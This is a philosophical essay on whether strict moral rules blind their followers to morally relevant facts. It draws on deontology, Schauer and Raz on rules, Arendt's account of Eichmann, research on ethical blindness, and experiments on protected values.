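# Rigid Moral Rules and Moral Blindness: Deontological, Rule-Consequentialist and Casuistic Replies

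## The objection and the theories it concerns

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong, or required, for reasons other than their consequences. Deontologists typically think that people should keep their promises and should not lie, torture or kill the innocent, and that these duties hold even when breaking them would do more good. Their main opponents, consequentialists, think that the rightness of an act depends ultimately on good and bad results, either those of the act itself or those of something else, such as a general rule that applies to it.

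Much of deontology's appeal comes from cases like Transplant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) discusses. Five of a surgeon's patients will die without new organs, and a sixth, healthy patient could supply them all. If only results count, and killing the healthy patient would have no further bad effects, the surgeon ought to kill him. Almost everybody finds that appalling, and deontologists have a simple explanation, which is that surgeons may not kill their patients, even to save a greater number.

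But as the number of lives at stake grows, the same refusal starts to look appalling too. The encyclopedia's example is a hidden nuclear device that will kill ten people, or a thousand, or a million, unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many people think a theory must be false if it implies that the torture is still wrong when a million would die.

### Two charges

That example illustrates only half of what critics hold against people who live by rules. At its strongest, the whole objection concerns a conscientious person who keeps a good rule without exception. Whoever framed the rule had ordinary cases in mind and could not foresee the rest, so sooner or later she will meet a case in which keeping it does terrible harm. Her conscientiousness makes things worse, since a less conscientious person would have broken the rule and done less damage. She may never find out, because under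 the rule a single fact about her situation settles what she should do (this would be a lie, that was a promise). Once she has found that fact, she has no reason to go on looking, and after twenty years of this she will have lost the habit.

Rigid moral rules face two charges. The outcome charge is that keeping a rule sometimes has terrible results. The charge of moral blindness is that the rule-keeper fails to notice a morally relevant feature of her situation, rather than noticing it and judging that something else outweighs it.

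The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the outcome charge by itself in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). He argued that any deontological system must clash with human welfare in some possible cases, and that anyone who sides with the system in those cases faces a "charge of heartlessness". He was appealing to readers who already care about everyone's welfare, and he conceded that W. D. Ross, a deontologist who thought people can simply come to see that the basic duties are true, could dismiss the charge as sentiment. Smart's deontologist need not be overlooking anything, since she may see the misery clearly and still keep the rule.

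Jonathan Dancy worries that people who rely on principles stop examining the case in front of them. He defends particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on principles, against generalism, the view that it does. "Generalism encourages a tendency not to look enough at the details", he writes, in a passage that *Neither Generalism nor Particularism* quotes and disputes. His objection is much broader than Smart's, because it also applies to people who would break any rule to avert a disaster, so long as they assume that what mattered in the last case must matter in the same way in this one. It is also a claim about how principles affect people's attention, and a philosophical argument can make such a claim plausible without showing that it is true. *Neither Generalism nor Particularism* replies that nobody can apply a principle without first judging the case. For example,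 a person has to look at a polite untruth to know whether it counts as a lie.

One of these charges can be true when another is false. For example, a school secretary must follow a rule that she may hand a child over only to an adult on the parents' list. One afternoon, someone not on the list comes to collect a child.

| | She keeps the rule | She breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **She notices what is at stake** | The child has a fever, the parents are not answering the phone and the grandmother is at the desk. The secretary takes all this in and still refuses, because she thinks that a list with exceptions protects nobody. | She sees the fever, has known the grandmother for years and understands what the list is for. She lets the child go home. |
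| **She does not notice** | She runs her finger down the list, fails to find the grandmother's name, says no and turns back to her screen. She never looks at the child. | A cheerful uncle asks for the child and she waves them both off. It does not occur to her that parents in a custody dispute depend on the list. |

The outcome charge applies to the secretaries who keep the rule, or at least to those whose refusal does serious harm, and the blindness charge applies to any secretary who fails to notice something that matters. Only the one who never looks up from her list is open to both. The colleague who notices the fever and still refuses is not blind, so a critic who thinks she chose badly has to argue that she gave the fever too little weight. The secretary who breaks the rule for the uncle overlooks the reason for the rule. She deserves more attention than she usually gets, because critics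 of rules tend to write as if only rule-keepers overlooked things.

An onlooker who sees only that the grandmother left without the child cannot tell which of the two refusals took place. Moral blindness also does not always cause harm. If the caller had been a stranger with a plausible story, the secretary who never looked up would have protected the child as well as anyone.

### The theories

McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontology* divides deontology into three parts: constraints, which forbid harming people in certain ways; duties that a person owes to particular others, such as friends, children or those to whom she has made a promise; and options, which permit her to do less than the most good she could. The constraints apply to each person's own conduct. If the only way to stop somebody else killing two innocent people is to kill one, a deontologist who accepts an absolute constraint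 against killing will refuse, even though more killings result. Such cases give the outcome charge some of its force, because the refusal leaves the world worse even if we count only killings.

Absolutism is the form of deontology in which certain acts are always wrong, whatever the consequences. Its most famous representative, Immanuel Kant, endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish" and thought it wrong to lie even to a would-be murderer.

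Not all deontologists are absolutists, though people often use "deontology" as if it meant absolutism. Ross held that the duty to keep a promise is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. Threshold deontologists hold that a prohibition gives way once the harm of keeping it passes a certain size. In *Deontology*, Piers Rawling explains the difference by the strength of a person's reason not to kill an innocent, which is infinite for the absolutist but finite for the moderate. Even a finite reason can be greater than the value of the good that the killing would do. So a moderate can condemn the surgeon in Transplant, as a simple consequentialist cannot, and still permit a killing that would save thousands. The example of the nuclear device is therefore an objection to absolutists but leaves moderates more or less untouched. Dancy's worry about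 attention applies to both.

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have better consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, measures consequences by adding up everyone's welfare, counting each person equally. On this view, promising and lying have no moral importance of their own, though the damage a broken promise does to trust counts as a consequence and can be large.

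According to rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. This set of rules is called the ideal code, and how to select it is a large, separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the idea to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should guide the framing of the rules, and that the rules should then directly guide what people do. Rule-consequentialists can agree with deontologists about whether an act is wrong in nearly every case, while giving different reasons for that judgment.

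Casuistry is the practice of deciding a hard case by comparing it with cases whose verdicts are settled. Suppose a customer realises on the way home that the cashier gave her ten pounds too much change. The casuist asks whether keeping it is more like taking money from the till or picking up a banknote in an empty street, and works through the similarities and differences until one comparison looks better. The casuist may never state a general rule. Because casuistry is a method of reaching verdicts, someone who practises it can hold almost any view about what ultimately makes acts wrong.

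### What makes an act wrong, and how to decide

Several of the replies to both charges depend on distinguishing a criterion of wrongness, which states what makes an act wrong, from a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. A theory can offer one without the other, and the two can conflict over a particular act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend act-utilitarians. He argued that critics who complained that nobody could apply the theory in practice had mistaken an account of what makes acts right for a set of instructions.

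John Stuart Mill compared moral rules with the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables that sailors used to work out their position because they could not do all the astronomy at sea. The astronomy determines the correct position, and the tables are the sailor's means of finding it. The real almanac always agrees with the astronomy, but Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, imagined tables that were right in 99% of cases, while only a laborious calculation was right in all of them. A sailor with no time for the calculation should still use the tables, and he acts sensibly even though they will give him the wrong position about once in a hundred times.

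Even someone with time to calculate can choose sensibly and still act wrongly by the act-consequentialist criterion. McNaughton and Rawling borrow an example from Donald Regan in which one act has an even chance of producing ten units of good or none, and another is certain to produce nine. The gamble is worth five on average, so a sensible agent takes the nine. But if the gamble would in fact have produced ten, her act was wrong by that criterion, even though she chose as she ought to have on the evidence she had.

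This is where the other common error comes in. It is natural to suppose that an act-consequentialist goes through life adding up the results of each option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialists almost never recommend this as a general way of making moral decisions, and its list of those who reject it includes Mill, Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore, R. M. Hare, Derek Parfit and Smart himself. They give four reasons:

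- People often do not know what the results of their options would be.
- Finding out can cost more than the decision is worth.
- People who do have the information make mistakes with it, above all when they are in a hurry or have something to gain. Smart's example is an unhappily married man who works out whether a divorce would be for the best, and who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underrate the harm to his children.
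- In a society where everyone knew that everyone else was calculating, nobody could rely on a promise.

The last reason is the most doubtful. Some philosophers, including John Harsanyi, have argued that trust would break down in such a society, but Peter Singer and David Lewis have argued that it would not. Most act-consequentialists find the other three reasons sufficient, so they tell people to decide by familiar rules (don't harm the innocent, don't steal, keep your promises, look after your family). They reserve their own criterion for judging the rules and, in hindsight, the acts.

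Critics who accuse deontologists of following rules blindly often recommend rules themselves. Smart, a sharp critic of rule-keeping, imagined a man who dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 to save someone from drowning. The drowning man is Hitler. By Smart's criterion the rescue is wrong, but Smart would still praise the rescuer, because the readiness to dive in generally does a great deal of good and praise strengthens it. Smart therefore approves of how the rescuer decided, even though the rescuer, like the secretary who never looked up, missed the most important fact about his situation.

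Separating criterion from procedure creates a problem. Suppose the best procedure for a person to follow leads her to one act, but a different act would have the best results. An act-consequentialist then seems to be advising her both to use the procedure and not to do what it recommends, which some philosophers regard as a paradox. The advice is no odder than telling the sailor to trust his tables while she cannot tell which occasions are the exceptions, but it is much odder once she knows that she is facing one.

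### What would count as an answer

The outcome charge is about verdicts, and a defender of rules can answer it in at least three ways. She can show that her procedure, properly followed, lets the agent break the rule when keeping it would have terrible results. She can accept the harsh verdict and argue that it is correct despite the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology lists six responses to catastrophe cases and finds only these two plausible, in the form of thresholds and absolutism. Her third option is to argue that people who allow themselves exceptions will, over a lifetime and counting their mistakes, do more harm than people who do not. That argument needs a factual premise about how often people misjudge, and without evidence for the premise it is promising but unsupported.

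None of this answers the blindness charge, which concerns what happens before the agent reaches a verdict. Only people, not criteria of wrongness, can overlook things, and whether they do depends on how they decide and how others have brought them up to decide. An answer must therefore identify a step in the procedure at which the agent has to find out more about the case than whether the rule covers it, and give some reason to believe that people who follow the procedure do find out more. A correct verdict is not enough, since the secretary who turned away a dangerous stranger without looking up got the right result but is as blind as she was before.

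In one respect, the outcome charge is harder to answer on its own than the blindness charge. An exception for disasters is useless to someone who does not notice the disaster, and Ross's weighing of duties goes wrong if one of the duties never comes to mind. Anyone who answers the outcome charge by making rules more flexible therefore relies on an attentive agent, and needs to answer the blindness charge as well. Absolutism requires less attention than more moderate views do, since the agent only has to recognise that an act is of the forbidden kind.

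## How a rule can hide a fact that matters

To follow a rule, a person has to put her case into a category. Categories are quick to use because they leave out most of the facts of a case. A fact that matters can get lost in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### An ambulance at the park gate

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, retell the dispute that followed. Hart wanted to show that a rule has a core of settled meaning. People may argue about bicycles and roller skates, but nobody has to think about morality to know that the ban covers an ordinary car. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working army truck from the Second World War that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He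 thought the truck was obviously allowed, and concluded that people cannot tell what a rule covers, even in the easiest cases, without knowing what it is for. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) lists some of the many later variations. Among all the variations, an ambulance makes the ban hardest to defend.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why any rule will produce cases like this. A rule is a generalisation that stands in for a purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible people from driving, but it fits that purpose only roughly. It is over-inclusive because it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless forty-year-olds drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, taken literally, admits a bear.

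A poor fit between a rule and its purpose does not by itself hide any facts. The keeper at the park gate can see both the ambulance and the man bleeding by the pond. What she does next depends on how she treats the ban on vehicles. If she treats it as a rule of thumb, she can look to its purpose and open the gate. If she treats it as what Schauer calls entrenched, the mere fact that the ambulance is a vehicle gives her a reason to keep it out, even when the purpose of the ban does not. Schauer regards these as the ends of a continuum. Somewhere between them is a keeper who decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule as one of the merits.

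Entrenchment affects attention because it narrows the questions that a person has to answer. Schauer describes a police officer who may ticket only drivers who exceed fifty-five miles an hour. She has to find out how fast the car was going, but she doesn't decide what speed is unlawful or which speeders to let off. An officer whose orders were simply to "ensure safe driving" would have to look at the road, the traffic and the driver. The first officer can still notice a woman in labour on the back seat, but she can finish her job without noticing.

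Under-inclusive rules can also hide facts that matter, though critics mention this less often. A waiter enforcing a no-dogs sign may let in other nuisances because the sign does not mention them. Schauer observes that stretching the rule to cover bears looks like a bigger claim to authority than exempting a guide dog. If so, officials will correct a rule's excesses more readily than its gaps, at the expense of the people the rule exists to protect.

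Struchiner and colleagues tested the dispute between Hart and Fuller in a set of experiments. In one, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant whose owner had banned dogs after one of them annoyed the customers. They then judged odd cases, such as a stuffed dog, a dog in a convincing pig costume, and a dog so placid that people took it for a toy. Across the studies, both the wording and the purpose of a rule influenced whether people thought someone had broken it, but the wording had more influence. Moral considerations mattered more when people answered spontaneously, and the wording mattered more in conditions that favoured analysis. So a failure to think is not the only reason people read rules literally. Still, judging whether someone has broken a rule is different from judging what to do, since a keeper can agree that the ambulance breaks the rule and still open the gate for it.

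### Reasons set aside

A person may also know all the relevant facts and, because of a rule, refuse to act on some of them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built much of his theory of rules and authority on this idea. An exclusionary reason, as he calls it, is a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The promise gives a person an ordinary reason to go, and also a reason not to be swayed by certain other considerations, such as slight tiredness or a neighbour's invitation to a delicious brunch. These are still good reasons to skip lunch, and the promise neither cancels nor outweighs them, but she may not break it because of them. The exclusion has limits, so she may still break the promise if an elderly relative urgently needs help.

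Some critics have taken Raz to mean that people should not even think about the excluded reasons. He denied this and said only that people must not act on them. For example, a parent who has promised to choose a school by looking only at the child's interests may find that the best school is expensive and far away. The parent keeps the promise but still notices and resents the fees and the commute, which really are reasons against the school.

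Extreme cases can have the same structure. Chappell, in *Virtues and rules*, discusses the Roman general Regulus, whom the Carthaginians sent home with a treaty proposal after making him swear to persuade the Senate or come back to die. He did not try to persuade the Senate, and he went back. In Horace's poem he knows what the torturer is preparing, and leaves as calmly as a man setting off for the country after a dull day's business. Someone might think Regulus was foolish, but not that he had overlooked anything.

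Rules may forbid more than acting on certain considerations. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, separates three things that an exclusionary reason might forbid: acting on a consideration, thinking of it, and reopening a settled question. Raz explicitly endorsed only the ban on acting, but Hatzistavrou finds the ban on reopening in Raz's own account of decisions, in which someone who has made up her mind refuses to "go on looking for more information and arguments". This ban is much closer to blindness because it can keep a person from ever learning a fact, while the ban on acting concerns facts she already knows. Hatzistavrou applies the ban on reopening to good personal rules as well. Somebody whose rule is not to smoke may idly think about the pleasures of smoking, but she may not seriously ask again whether the rule is a good one.

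How much an exclusion reduces people's attention to the facts therefore depends on its purpose. Some exclusions guard against a bad motive, as the parent's promise does, and leave people free to find out whatever they like. Raz also allowed for exclusions that save labour, time or anxiety. If a rule exists to spare people the labour of finding out, anyone who finds out anyway loses that benefit. Such a rule is meant to make people look less, so its defender can at most argue that the benefit justifies the loss of attention.

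Michael Moore, one of Raz's critics, objects that a ban on acting for certain reasons makes sense only if people can choose which of their motives they act on. If they can't, the safest way to obey would be to keep the excluded facts out of mind, and Raz's distinction between considering a reason and acting on it would not prevent moral blindness in practice.

### What the description leaves out

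Suppose a hospital takes patients off its waiting list when they miss two appointments, but allows its clerks to make exceptions for hardship. A clerk sees a patient marked "did not attend" twice on a printout and removes her name. She uses a wheelchair, and the hospital's lift was out of order on both days. The clerk is kind and would have made an exception at once if he had known, but the printout showed only the missed appointments.

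The park keeper could at least see the ambulance, but the clerk has only a description that records a non-attendance and does not mention a patient. A more flexible rule would not help him, because he already has all the flexibility he needs.

*Ethical Blindness* (Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage, 2011) collects real examples, including one in which managers saw "the end of an old and inefficient industry" while the people who lived nearby saw "families uprooted and lives destroyed". Descriptions can change what people do even when nothing else differs. Chugh and Kern report that, in their experiments, framing an outcome as a loss rather than a gain made people behave less ethically.

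Someone who decides by adding up consequences can also miss a fact that matters, because she has to describe the consequences first and can leave out some of the people affected. But the problem is serious for Kant, whose test applies to a maxim, a short statement of what a person means to do and why. The person writes the maxim herself, and if she leaves out the victim, it may pass the test. Kantians such as Barbara Herman reply that an agent must already have learned what is morally salient before she begins testing maxims.

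At worst, a description can hide who the victims were by calling them something else. *Eichmann, Arendt and Freud in Jerusalem* (Brunner, 1996) recounts a boast by Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Shortly before the end of the war, he told his associates that he would jump into his grave laughing because he had the deaths of five million Jews on his conscience. He always claimed afterwards that he had said "enemies of the Reich", not "Jews".

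### Eichmann's Kant

Eichmann also told his Israeli interrogators that he had tried all his life to follow the categorical imperative, the supreme principle of Kant's ethics. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, Judge Raveh asked him what he had meant. Eichmann replied that the principle of his will had to be one that could become the principle of a universal law, which is a respectable paraphrase of Kant. Peped's *Eichmann's trial invokes Kant* (2010) reproduces the exchange.

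Judge Raveh then asked whether deporting Jews had conformed to this, and Eichmann gave two conflicting answers. He said it had not, because he was acting under compulsion and a man under compulsion is not master of his own will, so he could not live by Kant from his transfer to Berlin until the end of the war. He also said he could build obedience to the authorities into the imperative, which would make them responsible. Raveh said he no longer knew what Eichmann's position was. Eichmann added that the version for ordinary people was "be true to the law, obedient, live an upright personal life".

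Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who reported on the trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), thought that Eichmann had unconsciously distorted Kant rather than abandoned him. As Brunner explains, she granted that Eichmann still believed that a law allows no exceptions and that acting against one's inclinations is a sign of doing one's duty. He even kept the demand to go beyond obedience and make the principle behind the law one's own. But he took that principle from "the will of the Führer", whereas Kant had derived it from practical reason.

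Kant asks a person to test what she proposes to do by whether she could will that everyone act in the same way. An order from a head of state has to pass this test like any other proposal, and it can fail. Eichmann's substitution makes the order itself the standard, which gives him no way to reject it. Kant's writings did offer Eichmann some support, since Kant opposed rebellion and, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, called obedience to whoever holds power a categorical imperative. But Kant made an exception for anything that conflicts with inner morality, and Eichmann himself conceded in court that violent killing could not be in the spirit of Kant's principle.

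Arendt called Eichmann "thoughtless". Young-Bruehl (2011), in *"Banality of Evil" as "Big Idea"*, explains that he could recite moral rules but could not ask himself, "Could I live with myself if I did this deed?" In Arendt's reconstruction, Eichmann learned in the summer of 1941 that extermination had become official policy. He spent about a month watching the early killing operations in Poland, which repelled him. Then the revulsion disappeared, and he ran the transports conscientiously. Arendt wrote that his conscience worked in the expected way for about four weeks and then began to work the other way around. None of his colleagues had raised a question, and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had presented killing on this scale as a heroic task for men who could bear the suffering of being executioners.

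If this is what happened, Eichmann is an odd example of moral blindness, because he had stood there and watched the killing. His response to what he had seen changed once he accepted a description in which the killers were the ones who suffered. He also testified that he had realised at Kulm, the site of the Chełmno death camp, that he could not for the time being live entirely by Kant's principle.

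Some historians deny that Eichmann was thoughtless. In *The Eichmann Trial*, reviewed by Lane (2011) in *I Was Just Following Orders*, Deborah Lipstadt relies on evidence from the trial and on documents released since, including Eichmann's memoir. She portrays him as a proactive and deeply antisemitic official, expert at deception, who was far more than a transport specialist passing on requests. Bettina Stangneth reached a similar view in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* from what he wrote and said in Argentina in the 1950s, when he was among Nazi sympathisers and not on trial. His boast about the grave, which Arendt reports, is also hard to reconcile with mere obedience.

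If Lipstadt and Stangneth are right, Eichmann used Kant as an excuse, and his case is poor evidence that handing over one's judgement makes a person blind. But Arendt's point about Kant does not depend on Eichmann. Anyone who treats an authority's word as the source of morality no longer checks whether that word is right. Raz defended authority but made deference conditional. He thought a soldier should follow the general when that makes him more likely to do what he has most reason to do than relying on his own judgement would. Somebody has to check whether that condition holds, and a person who has handed over her judgement completely will not.

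### Research on ethical blindness

Palazzo and colleagues offer a general account of how decent people come to miss such things. They define ethical blindness as a temporary inability to see the ethical dimension of a decision. The person acts against values that she really holds, does not realise that she is doing so, and is likely to return to her values when the situation changes. (Lipstadt's Eichmann would not qualify.)

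Palazzo and colleagues start from frames, the mental structures that people use to simplify a complicated situation. A frame highlights some features and masks others, and people can use only one at a time. This does no harm so long as they can switch, but a person can get stuck in one frame, which Palazzo and colleagues call rigid framing. Pressures around her can reinforce the frame or work against it. Some are close at hand, such as a boss, a unanimous group or a deadline, and others come from the beliefs and institutions of the wider society. The risk of getting stuck is greatest when all these pressures reinforce the same frame. Palazzo and colleagues imagine business-school graduates in a company focused mainly on profit, in a department where nobody dissents, in a society with great faith in free markets. They think this describes Enron before its collapse.

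The problem gets worse over time because people compare today's decision with yesterday's, not with where they started. A long series of small steps can therefore lead to a terrible result without any step seeming large. Similarly, anyone can tell a 30-gram weight from a 40-gram one, but most people struggle to tell 30 grams from 31. A former Enron executive recalled that a dubious practice smelled bad the first time and less bad the second.

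Palazzo and colleagues assembled this model from other people's experiments and from case histories, and did not test it themselves. Some of the experiments bear on single links in the chain. For example, managers were willing to discriminate against black or foreign job applicants when their superiors asked them to, particularly if they were already prejudiced. But these managers were behaving badly under pressure, and may have known what they were doing. For the claim that people fail to see a moral problem, Palazzo and colleagues rely on what people said afterwards. Dennis Gioia, who worked at Ford when it was selling the Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank, later asked himself why he had not seen the gravity of the problem. A German policeman who took part in the genocide in Poland and Russia said it occurred to him only later that it had not been right, but a man in his position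 has strong reasons to remember that he did not see the wrong at the time.

Research by Palazzo and colleagues gives critics of moral rules only limited support. Palazzo and colleagues say that any frame, including an ethical one, can blind people who use it rigidly, but nearly all of their examples concern profit, engineering or law. For ethical frames, they offer little beyond the outrage of Christian fundamentalists at people who violate sacred values and the history of religious killing, and neither is clearly a failure to notice anything. They also make a suggestion that helps defenders of moral rules. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many obeyed, and Palazzo and colleagues suggest that those who refused may have been applying a strong ethical frame of their own.

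### Rules as a protection against oneself

Defenders of strict rules have long argued that people who allow themselves exceptions tend to find the ones that suit them. In the *Groundwork*, Kant described people's tendency to quibble with strict laws of duty until the laws agree with their wishes. Smart's unhappily married man has the same problem. According to this reply, it is often the rule-breaker who overlooks how much she wants the answer she has reached.

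A rule might help her in two ways. It can make her face a fact she would rather ignore. Chappell imagines someone who needs a car to save an injured child, and who thinks that taking it would break the law and that leaving it would let the child bleed to death. The rule against theft is part of how she sees what is at stake, whichever way she decides. A rule also stays the same, which matters if people do drift in small steps. An employee who never accepts gifts from suppliers can tell that a bottle of wine breaks her rule. Her colleague, who judges each gift on its merits, compares the wine with last month's chocolates and sees little difference.

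Both ideas are plausible, but neither has much evidence behind it here. Strict rules can also make self-deception easier. An official who does not want the trouble of helping someone can tell himself that the rules leave him no choice, and he may come to believe it.

Even if rules don't help anyone notice morally relevant facts, they may still prevent mistakes. In an invented example, a rule gives the wrong verdict in 5 of 100 cases. An agent who feels free to depart from the rule corrects 4 of those 5 errors but wrongly departs from it in 8 of the other 95 cases. She makes 9 mistakes in total, compared with 5 if she had always followed the rule.

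| | Errors if she always keeps the rule | Errors if she departs when she thinks best |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cases in which the rule is wrong | 5 | 1 |
| 95 cases in which the rule is right | 0 | 8 |
| **All 100 cases** | **5** | **9** |

This agent spots four-fifths of the real exceptions and gets 87 of the 95 ordinary cases right. She still does worse than someone who never departs from the rule, because ordinary cases are nineteen times as common as exceptions, and even her modest error rate among them produces more mistakes than she avoids by spotting exceptions. If all mistakes are equally bad, her freedom to depart from the rule helps only if more than half of her departures are right, and here only 4 of 12 are.

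But some mistakes are worse than others. If the 5 exceptions are ambulances and the 8 wrong departures are ice-cream vans on the grass, she should certainly use her judgement. With these numbers, her judgement does less harm than strict rule-following if missing a justified exception is more than twice as harmful as making an unjustified one. The example also shows that noticing more does not guarantee deciding better, since she notices four important facts that a strict rule-keeper could easily miss and still makes more mistakes.

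Schauer argues that judges who stick to the wording of rules will often do better overall than judges who look for the best answer in each case. Tushnet (2026), in *First-, Second-, and Third-Order Reasons in Legal Institutions, with First Amendment Examples*, describes how an institution could use this idea. In one example, a supreme court oversees officials who grant permits for demonstrations, and it cannot hear every appeal. It finds that officials go wrong unusually often when they consider how a hostile crowd might react. So it orders them to ignore hostile crowds, even though it agrees they are relevant.

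Sooner or later the court will face a case in which this rule gives the wrong result. If it makes an exception, officials will invent others by analogy, and the exceptions will acquire qualifications until everyone is back to judging each case on its merits. Tushnet has a strong sense that this eventually happens in one area of law after another, but he admits he cannot prove it. If the court refuses the exception, it knowingly makes the world worse in that case. He cites Justice Kennedy, who in the flag-burning case *Texas v. Johnson* knowingly accepted a result he disliked to preserve the rule.

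Tushnet's officials can safely ignore the crowd because judges have already considered it and counted the mistakes. An individual with a rule of her own has to do both the judges' job and the officials'. She can choose the rule when she is calm and follow it when she isn't, but no higher court reverses her decisions, and nobody tells her how often she was wrong. She has to estimate for herself whether she departs from the rule wrongly eight times in a hundred or only twice, and self-deception can distort that estimate as easily as it distorts the decisions.

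## Experiments on whether rule-followers ignore consequences

Since the 1990s, psychologists have been testing whether people with firm moral rules pay less attention to harm. They usually describe a situation and ask people what they would do, or what they think is right. The answers can show whether people who refuse to break a rule also stop caring how much damage the refusal does. They cannot show whether deontology is true, since a theory of what makes acts wrong does not predict how people will answer.

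### Values that people refuse to trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people will not trade for anything else, especially money. For example, someone might think that no economic gain could justify cutting down an ancient forest. Baron and Spranca suggested that such values come from deontological rules about actions. If so, that person objects to taking part in the felling, and should care less about the number of trees cut down than someone who simply wants more forest.

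In five studies, participants answered questions about several values or stated how much they would pay to prevent a harmful action. When they refused to trade a value, they also tended to be indifferent to the amount of harm, to get angry at the thought of a trade, and to deny that anyone needed to make one. The pattern held even when the experimenters could not tell which values a participant had in mind, so a wish to look committed cannot fully explain it.

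Lim and Baron repeated the test in 1996 with 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States. The students considered twenty actions, such as logging untouched forest or exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, they could say that they did not oppose it, would allow it for a great enough benefit, or would not allow it under any circumstances. They chose the last answer, which marks a protected value, 54.5% of the time. Lim and Baron also asked whether it was worse for twice as many people to take the action than for only a few. Among students who opposed an action but would accept a trade, 50% said yes. Among those with a protected value, only 36% did, although they felt more strongly about the issue.

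This is weak evidence for the critics of rules. Half of the students who were willing to trade also denied that doubling the number of wrongdoers made things worse. The question is also about how many people do wrong, which is not quite the same as how much harm they cause.

Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, tested whether people with protected values are especially reluctant to cause harm through action rather than through inaction. In one of their scenarios, a dam threatens twenty species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out two species downstream. Participants said whether they would open the dam and gave the largest number of downstream extinctions they would accept. Some would not accept even one. People with protected values gave lower numbers in three experiments, and in two of these they also showed a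 weak tendency to ignore how many harmful acts were involved.

A low number need not show insensitivity to consequences, though psychologists have often treated it as a sign of that. Someone who would open the dam if it caused five extinctions, but not if it caused six, is paying attention to the numbers. She thinks that causing an extinction is about four times as bad as allowing one. A deontologist whose prohibitions have thresholds would answer the same way. Only a person who refuses at every number might be ignoring the numbers, and even she may have considered them and decided that they don't matter enough.

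### How firmly people hold them

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven experiments to test whether people mean it when they say "no matter how great the benefits". In the first, they interviewed 50 students about thirteen situations, including child labour and lead water pipes. The students initially gave absolute answers 57% of the time. When the interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would justify the action, they found one for about half of these answers, but they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

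A later experiment with 63 people compared values that participants had to find exceptions to with values they could think about freely. Among participants who faced both kinds, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for the values they had to question and barely changed for the others. People seem not to have looked for exceptions unless asked. This supports the blindness charge more directly than any of the results about fish, because it concerns what comes to mind before people reach a verdict.

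Participants' absolute answers also weakened when harm became unlikely. Forty-nine people played an official deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, make a wild plant extinct. Some said they would approve it only if it did no harm at all. Yet in the cases where they had said this, they approved the wheat 43% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten million and the benefit was certain. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it less than 8% of the time.

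In the last experiment, 29 participants held both protected and ordinary values, and the amount of harm influenced their answers about both. Baron and Leshner, who called protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", found no significant difference between the two effects, although a sample this small could easily miss one.

Philosophers often defend people's strict rules on the grounds that exceptions exist but people are bad at recognising them. Few people in these experiments gave this reason. When Baron and Leshner offered it to 50 participants as one of several answers, participants chose it only 9% of the time. In 28% of cases, they said the action was wrong as a general rule but that people should make exceptions if they were sure enough. In 38%, they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable.

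Some people also avoid hard choices by denying that they exist. Fifty-two participants imagined being the American president and having to cut one of two government programmes. When they had protected values for both, they said in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when they had protected values for neither. Someone who believes this has little reason to find out the consequences of following her rule. But only a minority of responses took this view, and in two-thirds of the conflicts between protected programmes, participants did not think that either cut would be morally wrong.

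### What the question draws attention to

Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, suspected that the dam question itself made people with protected values look indifferent. They gave 74 undergraduates the dam scenario and two others, about sending food to one of two refugee camps and about swapping a small forest for a larger one. Half of the students had to name the largest harm they would accept, as in Ritov and Baron's experiments. The other half answered yes or no to each harm on a list, such as whether they would open the dam if it killed two, six, ten, fourteen or eighteen species downstream.

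Among students who had to name a number, those with more protected values accepted less harm (a correlation of −.57, on a scale from −1 to 1). But among students who went through the list, those with more protected values accepted more harm to prevent a greater one (a correlation of .38). The two groups had different students, so the experiment does not show that any individual changed her mind.

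Bartels and Medin explain the reversal by what each format draws attention to. Having to name a number makes people think about whether to cause any harm at all. People take the list to mean that some trade is expected, so they compare the losses, and those who care most about fish want to save as many as they can. Daniel Kahneman suggested an analogy to them. A woman who respects an heirloom may be reluctant to sell it at any price, but if she does sell, the same respect may make her insist on the best price.

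This is a plausible explanation, but they did not measure attention separately. Their scoring is also questionable, as Baron pointed out. A student who said yes all five times got the highest score for sensitivity to quantity, although her answer never changed with the quantity. She may simply have decided that someone ought to open the dam.

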